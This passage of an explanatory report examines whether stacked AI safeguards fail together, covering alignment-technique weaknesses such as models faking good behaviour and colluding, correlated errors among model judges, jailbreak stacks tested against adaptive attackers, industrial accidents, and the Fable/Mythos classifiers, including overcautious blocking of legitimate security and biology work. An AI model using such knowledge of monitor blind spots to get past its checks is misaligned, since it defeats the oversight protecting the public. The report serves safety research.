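- **AI ratings:** another model does the rating, following principles that people have written.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger one will outgrow its teacher's mistakes.
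- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one.

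For each technique, they considered seven conditions that might make it fail. They chose the conditions by reading the literature critically and filled in each cell by reasoning about how the technique works. In this version of their table, "yes" means the technique is prone to fail under that condition, and a question mark means they were unsure.

| Condition | Human ratings | AI ratings | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
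|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot bear the cost | No | No | No | ? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes the model misbehave broadly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
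| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The last weakness is the most widely shared, affecting six of the seven techniques. For example, a model might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training. Four other conditions each affect four techniques.

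Human ratings, AI ratings and weak-to-strong training share five weaknesses, so combining them may add much less protection than the number of techniques suggests. They are also among the easiest to use, because they fit how developers already train models. Debate and representation engineering overlap only in the last row. Dung and Mai consider them a promising combination, although it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

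Some of the table's judgements could easily have gone the other way. The paper's discussion describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, while the table marks it as prone to neither. The discussion also treats sudden gains in ability as a weakness of Scientist AI, where the table has a question mark. If iterated amplification is prone to deception, then deception affects five techniques.

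Even a perfectly accurate table would not give a joint failure rate, which depends on how likely each condition is and how often each technique fails when it occurs. Suppose a condition has a 5% chance of arising, and two techniques each fail half the time when it does and never otherwise. If their failures are otherwise unrelated, both fail 1.25% of the time, twenty times the rate given by multiplying their individual failure rates. If the condition always defeats both, the table has the same two entries, but both fail 5% of the time, and adding more techniques with the same weakness would not lower that rate.

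### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All these formulas average over inputs that arrive in fixed proportions. Eckhardt and Lee explicitly assume that each input is drawn at random, unaffected by the ones before it. That may be reasonable for readings from an aircraft's sensors, but an adaptive attacker chooses inputs and learns from the ones that fail.

A low miss rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If a stack of safeguards misses a random 1% of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance. An attacker who can recognise promising inputs needs fewer attempts.

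In the example with five inputs, two randomly chosen programs fail together 0.37% of the time in ordinary use. If someone always submits the hardest input, which defeats 70% of possible programs, both fail 49% of the time. If that person knows the two programs and finds an input that defeats both, both fail every time. The risk then depends on whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find, not on how rarely it turns up by chance. Yang, who measured φ without an adaptive attacker, warns against treating a good score as protection from an attack aimed at what all the safeguards miss.

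Testing each safeguard against its own attacker does not solve the problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful behaviour past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each?
- Does the same prompt get past both safeguards?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the whole stack?

The correlation formula applies only to a single prompt. Two safeguards might each fail to stop requests for the same dangerous instructions, but only when the requests are worded differently, so that neither wording gets past both. The success rate against the whole stack can also differ from what separate tests suggest, because one safeguard may change the input to the next and because a prompt has to get past all of them at once. To learn how well the stack resists attack, a developer has to let attackers try to defeat all the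 safeguards together.

Independent safeguards can lengthen an attacker's search, but by how much depends on what the attacker can learn along the way. A combination lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. A stack that reveals which safeguard blocked a request may help an attacker in the same way.

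## Experiments on whether AI safeguards fail together

Researchers tested whether separately written programs fail independently long before anyone combined AI safeguards. In the best-known test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) compared 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

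Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student allowed for only one of these angles. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. The students' training does not seem to explain the overlap, because all the shared faults in the first analysis appeared in programs from both universities. One explanation Knight and Leveson considered was that some parts of the problem are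 harder for everyone, an effect Eckhardt and Lee had modelled a year earlier.

### Programs written by AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of the students. These agents are language models with tools that let them write, run and correct code. The researchers tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the same kind of entry test. Out of a million inputs, 429 caused two or more of these programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

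Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs of programs in different languages that each failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs tested the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

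Majority voting still removed about two-thirds of the failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that took a vote failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, each group would have averaged less than one failure.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of work, covering 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. They compared how often two solutions failed the same tests with how often this would happen by chance, given how many tests each solution failed. In about 66% of the pairs, failures overlapped significantly more than expected by chance, and the figure rose to 72% on extreme inputs, such as the largest a program must handle.

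Voting among five solutions to a programming problem raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement expected if the solutions had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five, the figure was 24%. Using different models helped more than using different languages, and asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. A developer who gives one model two sets of instructions and counts the results as two safeguards may therefore gain little, although programming problems are only a rough substitute for harmful requests.

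### Mistakes that language models share

Many AI safeguards are language models that judge requests or answers, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies.

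A model that grades other models without an answer key marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the same problem in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. An earlier measure therefore counts only the agreement beyond chance:

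Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence.

In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, and differences in accuracy did not fully explain this preference. For example, a large Qwen model scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. The study also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

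That appears to conflict with Nogueira and colleagues, who found that the failures of stronger models were more distinct from those of other models. The studies measured different things, which may explain some of the difference. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and checked whether the wrong answers matched. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same test. The second measure is more relevant to a stack of safeguards, because a safeguard that can only block or allow a request can miss a harmful one in only one way, by allowing it. Two models could give the same wrong answer whenever both were wrong and still make a useful pair if they were rarely wrong about the same question.

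Shared mistakes can still make a group of models worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. A safeguard stack usually stops a request if any one safeguard blocks it, rather than by majority vote. It can therefore stop a harmful request that only one safeguard detects, but it also blocks every harmless request that any safeguard flags by mistake.

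### A rule-based gate and four model judges

Yang directly tested a stack of safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do. An agent with access to a company's systems can delete a database or publish a password in a single step, so developers may check each action before it runs. Yang collected 1,119 proposed actions, including 560 that were dangerous enough that they should be blocked.

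The stack had one rule-based gate and four model judges. The gate compared the text of an action with 174 fixed patterns, without using a language model. The judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models of different sizes. Each could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it to a person for review.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If they had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but they both missed 5.2%, or 29 of the 560. The gate alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but pairing it with one of them worked better than pairing the two judges. The gate and that judge both missed only 1.3% of the actions, very close to the 1.4% predicted for independent safeguards.

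The formula behind Yang's count of equivalent independent safeguards, or effective layers, is:

Effective layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate)

ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is the geometric mean, which for two safeguards is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The two judges have 1.32 effective layers. The gate and the judge have 2.06, which is above 2 because they missed slightly fewer cases together than independent safeguards would have.

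The count depends on how to treat an action that a judge sends for review. If a person is waiting to examine it, the judge has caught it. If nobody is, the judge hasn't stopped it. Yang had no data on human reviewers and reported both versions:

| Stack | Effective layers if review counts as a catch | Effective layers if review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
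| Gate and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| All four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| Gate and all four judges | 2.25 | 2.77 |

The four judges together therefore provided less protection than two independent judges would have. The result in the last row is very uncertain because the whole stack missed only two actions.

Counting a referral for review as a catch or a miss can change how good a safeguard looks. GPT-5.5 referred 47 dangerous actions for review, far more than any other judge. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Yang found five conclusions that reversed with the definition, each time in favour of the judge that referred actions most often.

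Another weakness Yang reports is that the count can exceed 1 even when the second safeguard is useless, if the two miss rates differ. For example, the formula gives 1.33 for a safeguard that misses 1% of cases and a useless partner that misses 10%. The minimum count with a useless partner was close to 1 for most of Yang's pairs, so this weakness does not explain the gap between the gate and the judges.

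*Nine judges, two effective votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied a related idea from survey statistics to panels of model judges, and its title states the result. Yang points out that Kohli's two votes and Yang's own 1.3 layers measure different quantities. They agree only in the general sense that adding judges helped much less than one would expect from the number of judges.

Using judges from different companies did not clearly help. Yang added a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, and pairing it with the others gave between 1.26 and 1.43 effective layers, about the same as pairs from a single company. The gate probably does better because it works by a different method, but one gate isn't enough to establish that.

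### What the gate did and did not add

A safeguard's accuracy when tested alone poorly predicted what it added to the stack. Yang took each set of three judges and counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but an added safeguard caught. When review counted as a miss, the gate caught 86 such actions across the four sets and a fourth judge caught 22. When review counted as a catch, the gate caught 31 and a fourth judge caught 21.

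Yang then gave the gate extra rules for cloud services. These cut the gate's miss rate by 20%, but the stack as a whole caught no more than before, because the judges had already caught almost all the actions the new rules covered. A developer who measured only the gate would have seen a clear improvement.

The gate also missed a much larger share of dangerous actions in areas its default rules did not target, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains. It missed 52.9% of the 87 actions in that collection, compared with about 6% in each of the other two. Its developers had tuned it on one of those two collections and had added rules after seeing some of the cases in the other. Safeguards need low miss rates as well as independence, because a gate that misses half of all cases lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently.

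All three collections came from the project that built the gate, so Yang also tested the safeguards on a set of risky programs from another team. Every safeguard missed most of them. With review counted as a miss, and on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs containing the gate scored between 0.43 and 0.49, and pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. Pairing a judge with the gate still gave less overlap than pairing it with another judge, but the gate's failures no longer looked independent of the judges'.

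Yang does not claim independence even for the main results. Failing to detect a link is weak evidence that there is none, particularly with only about seven joint misses. So Yang set a test in advance, based on the ratio by which one safeguard's odds of missing change when the other misses. The ratio is 1 if the two are independent, and a pair would pass if the data were compatible only with ratios between 0.5 and 2. After Yang corrected for testing four pairs, none passed. For the gate and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with any ratio from 0.31 to 10.

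A second test required only that the correlation φ be below 0.30. All four pairs that included the gate passed, but so did a pair of judges that clearly failed together. Yang had decided beforehand that a test such a pair could pass would prove nothing, and so discarded this one. Many claims that safeguards are independent would probably fail the same check.

### Seven safeguards against an adaptive attacker

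Nobody in Yang's experiment was trying to get past the stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed did include an adaptive attacker, in the form of a program that searched automatically for ways to make a model answer 100 harmful requests. They protected two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b, with seven safeguards:

- two filters that look for unusual text
- a guard model that classifies requests and answers
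- two probes that read the protected model's internal activity
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a method that runs altered copies of the request and takes a majority vote

Their three questions about joint failure, which cover separate attacks, shared prompts and the whole stack, turned out to have quite different answers.

Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked each safeguard separately and compared which requests succeeded. Excluding the guard model, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. They also attacked Vicuna several times with no safeguards, and the results of pairs of these attacks had an average correlation of 0.620. Correlations of about this size can therefore occur without safeguards, so the correlations between safeguards don't by themselves show that the safeguards share serious weaknesses.

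No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.026, which is less than the difference of up to 0.094 between the three estimates of the baseline. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that any two safeguards shared a weakness beyond what the requests and the attack produced. Much of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

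The cause of joint failures matters to anyone trying to fix a stack, because replacing one safeguard with a different type may not help if some requests are hard for all of them. It matters less to the people the stack is supposed to protect, because a request that gets past two safeguards does the same harm whether the cause is a shared flaw or shared difficulty.

Difficulty probably explains part of Yang's result too. It accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it, and Yang concluded that the data were not enough to determine the share. Yang also compared the judges' results with correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 from an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's work. Alotaibi and Ahmed have since acknowledged that an earlier version let attacks on different safeguards repeat the same search, which can make the safeguards look more alike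 than they are. The similarity between those figures and Yang's therefore only weakly supports either result.

For the second question, they ran the same 800 attack prompts through every safeguard. One filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Two more safeguards blocked very few. A high correlation can therefore mean either that two safeguards have the same blind spot or that neither blocks attacks. Comparing each safeguard with the unprotected model on the same prompts distinguishes the two cases.

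The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts and provided most of the stack's protection. In the separate attacks, it cut the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. However, a second automated attacker using a different method succeeded 19% of the time with about one-thirtieth as many tries, so the guard model's low miss rate depended partly on the first attacker.

The third question was how the whole stack performs. Without the guard model, the other six safeguards together let through 57.3% of the attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted 47.3% by counting the requests that succeeded against all six when each was tested alone. The best single safeguard let through 64.7%, so adding the other five reduced the rate by only 7.4 percentage points, less than half the predicted 17.4. Four stacks of two safeguards also did worse than predicted, and none of them let through fewer attacks than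 its better member alone.

With the guard model included, the stack let through about 2%, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, a difference too small for the experiment to confirm. The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests. The guard model alone refused 26, and combining the separate refusals of all seven safeguards gave a prediction of 60. The stack refused another 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself, because some safeguards changed what the others received. On this evidence, the six additional safeguards blocked many more harmless requests and added almost no measurable protection.

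McKenzie and colleagues (2026) likewise reached a 71% success rate against a stack that had completely stopped a standard attack.

### Applying the results to frontier systems

Neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of safeguards that a leading developer uses to protect its best models. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna partly because it is weakly protected, and joint failures can't be studied in safeguards that almost never fail. When they repeated the experiment on Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the attacks on the unprotected model succeeded for only about 15 of the 100 requests. The three estimates of the baseline correlation were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, which are too far apart to provide a usable baseline.

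The same difficulty grows as safeguards improve. In one of Yang's collections, the gate and each judge had no joint misses in 129 dangerous actions, but a pair with a true joint miss rate of 2.3% would produce that result about one time in twenty. If two safeguards each missed one case in a thousand and their misses were independent, both would miss the same case one time in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate was no higher than that, a developer would need about three million harmful test cases without a joint miss.

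Ruling out severe dependence takes far fewer cases. A developer could collect 300 cases that got past the first safeguard and run them through the second. If the second caught every one, the developer could be fairly confident that it misses no more than about 1% of what the first lets through. This would distinguish a useful second safeguard from a copy of the first, though it would not prove that the two are independent. The result would hold only for cases like those in the sample, and an attacker would look for other kinds.

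Yang's judges also never saw one another's verdicts, though monitors in a working stack might. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of problems when they work alone, but 30% when each relies on the other to be careful. Even if their misses are otherwise independent, together they miss 9%, barely less than the 10% that one checker misses alone. Testing each checker alone would not reveal the higher miss rate.

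The experiments also used models of widely different ages. Yang's judges were much more recent than the models that Alotaibi and Ahmed protected. Ron and colleagues used agents from 2026, while Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues used models available by early 2025. All of the experiments found some form of shared failure, so it would be surprising if it had disappeared from the newest models. It is not yet known how strong it is in those models or whether it is still growing with capability.

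The exact figures are the results least likely to carry over. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus but found that the service had supplied an older one for 50 of 112 batches, mostly with only a log field to show it. When Yang repeated the work with fixed versions, individual judges' miss rates changed considerably, but the overall pattern did not. With review counted as a miss, two judges still provided between 1.2 and 1.4 effective layers, and the gate with a judge provided about 2. A frontier developer could reasonably conclude that a second safeguard should work by a different method from the first. It would still need to test whether its own pair provided two effective layers, and test again whenever either safeguard changed.

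## Accidents and service records in which several safeguards failed at once

Experiments can measure how often safeguards fail together, while accident investigators can trace a single joint failure to its cause. Investigators have done this in detail for three industrial accidents in which one cause defeated safeguards that engineers had counted as separate. The safeguards shared a location at Sioux City, a design on the first Ariane 5 rocket, and an environment at Fukushima Daiichi.

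### Sioux City: three hydraulic systems in one tail

The control surfaces of a large airliner are too heavy for pilots to move by hand, so hydraulic fluid under pressure moves them. The DC-10 had three separate hydraulic systems, each driven by a different engine, and could fly and land with only one. Its manufacturer, Douglas, kept the pipes apart by running one system down the left side of the fuselage and another down the right, and keeping the third towards the rear. The aircraft also had reserve pumps and a small generator that the crew could lower into the airstream.

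All three hydraulic systems had to reach the control surfaces in the tail, where one of the three engines was also mounted. In July 1989, that engine's fan disk, the heavy hub that holds the fan blades, broke apart on United Airlines flight 232. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the debris disabled all three systems. The crew lowered the generator and switched on an auxiliary pump, but the systems had no fluid left to pump. The extra pumps and the generator protected against a loss of power but could not replace lost fluid.

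The pilots, helped by an off-duty instructor, steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the right wing struck the ground first and the aircraft rolled over and burned. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died in the accident and another died 31 days later.

Douglas had satisfied the FAA that no single engine failure would endanger the aircraft. The Board concluded in hindsight that Douglas should have protected the hydraulic systems better against engine debris. It also criticised the FAA, which had published no guidance on designing for such debris until 1988, although engines of this type had entered service in the early 1970s.

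A second group of safeguards had failed before the flight. The disk had contained a flaw since its manufacture, and a crack had grown from it. Over 17 years, inspectors examined the disk six times with a fluorescent fluid that seeps into cracks and glows under ultraviolet light. At the last inspection, 760 flights before the accident, the crack was nearly half an inch long. Investigators found traces of the fluid on the broken surface, so it had entered the crack, but the inspector still missed it. The crack would normally also have been detectable at several earlier inspections, although the unusual metal around the flaw may have hidden it.

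All six inspections used the same method and five took place in the same workshop, so they were not six independent safeguards. The Board noted that inspectors mostly work alone, with little supervision. The crack was also in a part of the disk where inspectors rarely find anything, so they may have looked there less carefully. The Board wanted a "second set of eyes" for critical parts, and more automated inspection.

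The Board saw no inherent advantage in fitting more hydraulic systems of the same kind. It asked for research into backup controls with a different source of power. For existing DC-10s, Douglas designed a valve that closes off one system ahead of the tail, so the crew keeps some control if debris cuts the pipes behind it. The drawback is that a leak in that system can cut off its supply to the tail while the other two are working normally, although the crew gets a warning.

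### Ariane 5: two copies of one program

The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two identical guidance units, which measured its movement and orientation. One was active and the other was on standby, and both ran the same software. On the rocket's first flight, in June 1996, both failed about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket through these steps:

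1. The software came from the earlier Ariane 4. It included a routine for aligning the guidance unit before launch, which kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off even though Ariane 5 had no use for it by then.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. One number in the routine became too large for the space the programmers had given it, which could hold nothing above 32,767.
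3. The standby unit hit this error and shut down. The active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later.
4. The flight computer read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.
5. The rocket veered sideways into the airflow, began to break up and destroyed itself.

The programmers had known that numbers of this kind could overflow. They protected four of the seven at risk and left the other three unprotected to save computing time. They judged that those three would stay within limits, which was true on Ariane 4.

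The decision to shut down a faulty unit also made sense for the fault its designers had in mind, such as a broken chip in one unit. The other unit is then probably healthy, and switching to it is the best response. But a software error is present in every copy, so on that trajectory the second unit was certain to fail with the first, as any further copies would have been. In the beta-factor model, β was 1 for this cause.

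Testing did not reveal the error because the specification for the guidance units did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. Engineers simulated the whole flight with software that imitated the units instead of the units themselves. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's announcement of the findings, describes the two units as failing simultaneously.

ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists remedies for different steps in the chain of failures. It recommends switching off the alignment routine at lift-off, testing as much real equipment as possible with realistic data, and keeping every sensor sending its best available data. With that last change, both units would still have had the software error, but the rocket might not have lost its guidance because of it.

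### Fukushima Daiichi: backup power below the waterline

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so the cooling systems still need electricity for days. Fukushima Daiichi could draw on outside power lines, 13 emergency diesel generators and batteries.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the backup generators started as intended. Within an hour, a tsunami reached about 14 or 15 metres at the plant, whose sea walls were designed for 5.5 metres. The water flooded the generators. "They were drowned," a nuclear power engineer at the International Atomic Energy Agency says in the agency's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*. The water also reached some of the batteries, and three reactor cores melted.

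Most of the plant's generators relied on seawater for cooling, but three were air-cooled and so did not need the pumps on the shore. Two of those three stayed dry but became useless when the flood reached the switchgear that connected them to the plant. The third kept running, and operators shared its power between reactors 5 and 6, neither of which melted down. An air-cooled generator could still be lost if the flood reached anything else it depended on.

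The flood also made it harder for operators to respond. At the worst-hit reactors, they worked in darkness with almost no instruments, so they could not easily tell what state the reactors were in.

The same earthquake cut the outside power lines and raised the wave that caused the flood. An analyst who multiplied the probabilities of the power loss and the flood as if they were independent would have badly underestimated the chance of both happening on the same afternoon. LOPA requires safeguards to be independent of the initiating event, which rules out that kind of multiplication here.

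According to SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary of the agency's findings, the IAEA concluded after the accident that defence in depth "remains valid", but that each layer needs enough independence, redundancy, diversity and protection to keep one hazard from challenging them all at once.

### Why accident reports do not give failure rates

These three inquiries show that common-mode failure happens in systems that capable engineers designed, tested and approved, but not how often, because investigators choose accidents in which the safeguards failed. If an engine bursts, cuts one hydraulic pipe and leaves the crew with two working systems, the aircraft lands and the event may get little attention. An engineer needs to know about those events too in order to estimate β.

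While investigating the Sioux City crash, the NTSB looked for records of engine parts breaking through their casings, but the most recent data it could readily obtain ended in 1983. It recommended that the FAA collect records of such failures worldwide, so that designers could base their assumptions on more than the latest crash.

Ariane 5 is partly an exception. Two identical programs given the same input will always fail together, so one flight was enough to show that a second copy gave no protection against that error, though not how many other errors the software contained.

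### One AI model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic releases the same model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards, which makes the pair useful for studying AI safeguards in service. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Any difference in what users can do with Fable and Mythos therefore comes from the safeguards.

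The main safeguards on Fable are classifiers, and those for biology are separate, smaller AI systems. When a classifier detects a risky request, it passes the request to an older, less capable model instead of ending the conversation. In the system card, the technical report published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. With the cybersecurity classifiers on, Fable 5 performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 was answering the requests.

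The classifiers block a good deal of legitimate work. Security professionals break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses, and their requests may look the same as a criminal's. Anthropic expected to block such work on Fable 5 until it could better restrict access to people it knew to be acting in good faith. At launch, the biology classifiers blocked nearly all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company later consulted experts, revised the written rules that define what the classifier should catch, and retrained it on new data produced from those rules.

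That process may share a weakness with Ariane 5's. If the written rules leave out a dangerous kind of request, training data based on them will probably leave it out too, and so may any test that checks the classifier against the same rules. Outside experts reduce this risk if they think of dangers the rules omit.

Anthropic uses other safeguards when its own staff run the models. Its August 2026 risk report covers monitoring after the fact, sealed-off environments, reviews of proposed code changes, classifiers that can block an action, and security for the model's weights. These mainly protect against a model that misbehaves, so they do not add to the safeguards between the public and a dangerous answer.

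### How testers attacked the safeguards

Before and around the launch of Fable 5, several groups tried to get past its cybersecurity safeguards. SC World's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports the results of Anthropic's automated attacks and of a public programme that rewarded people for finding jailbreaks. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the safeguards, and *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reports its result, which it took from a commentary on Anthropic's system card.

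| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacks | Up to 400 turns per task, with the chance to go back after a block | 5.4% succeeded, against 56.6% for Opus 4.8 |
| Public reward programme | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, and two that worked on particular tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours for a single question, and two days to extend this to longer tasks by AI agents | Testers got past the safeguards in both cases |

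The newer model did much better than the older one against automated attacks. These attacks are more informative than a fixed list of harmful requests because the attacker can keep trying. Anthropic cautioned that the tasks were mostly simple and unlike real attacks, and reported no successful jailbreaks so far on more complex and realistic ones.

In the other two results, a thousand hours of public effort produced no universal jailbreak, while government specialists needed only hours to get an answer they should not have received. The tests had different goals, since a jailbreak for one question need not be universal, and the testers' skill probably mattered as well. Hours of effort are therefore a poor measure of a safeguard's strength unless the developer also describes the testers. *Five Things* argues that the safeguards are a bet that most attackers are not skilled enough, and that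 they cannot be the only protection.

Each successful attack got past every safeguard that could have stopped the answer in time, including the model's own training to refuse. But a success rate for the whole stack does not show how much each safeguard contributed. The 5.4% could come from an excellent classifier in front of a model that refuses very little, or from two weaker safeguards that rarely miss the same attacks. A developer would need to know which combination it had before changing either safeguard.

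*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the September release of Fable 5.1, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. If so, the classifiers had noticed something suspicious each time and handed the request to a model that was easier to attack. This could still reduce the harm, because the weaker model is less able to give dangerous help. These cases further complicate the count, because each could be recorded as a catch or a miss. Yang faced the same kind of choice with judges that referred actions to a human reviewer.

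Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release reports a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, unchanged biology safeguards, and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher biological threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorsed the decision but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have changed its mind. All of these results come from the developer's own documents or from commentary on them, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to include. The Norwegian research centre Simula assessed the transparency of the June system card in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics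 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, comparing it with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, which Anthropic disputed. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of the model soon afterward. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company responded by withdrawing the model worldwide.

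A single jailbreak technique had prompted the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that both models were back by 1 July and that Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

This may have been a common-mode failure, since one technique got a result that several safeguards were supposed to prevent. To establish that, an investigator would have to find out which safeguards examined the requests, what result each gave, and why they all let the requests through. The technique may have disguised the request so well that neither the classifier nor the model recognized it as harmful. Alternatively, the classifier may have been the only real obstacle, and the model would have answered even an undisguised request. In that case there was only one effective safeguard,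 and the remedy would be to build another rather than make the existing ones more different from each other.

A high block rate for the new classifier shows that Anthropic closed one gap, but not whether any other safeguard would have stopped the same technique if the classifier had missed it. SecureBio argues that the episode exposed how little infrastructure exists for making such decisions deliberately and with clear reasons. It warns that improvising would be more dangerous with a biological threat, where the risk is harder to observe and measure.

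Other shared causes could weaken several AI safeguards without a clever request. A mistake in training could affect both a model and the classifier trained on its output, a faulty configuration could switch off several monitors, and a stolen password could give an intruder access to several systems that share a login. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is not evidence for or against any of these possibilities.

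After incidents in service came to light, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the September system card. It kept the assessment at "low" for Mythos 5.2.

### The pauses of November 2026

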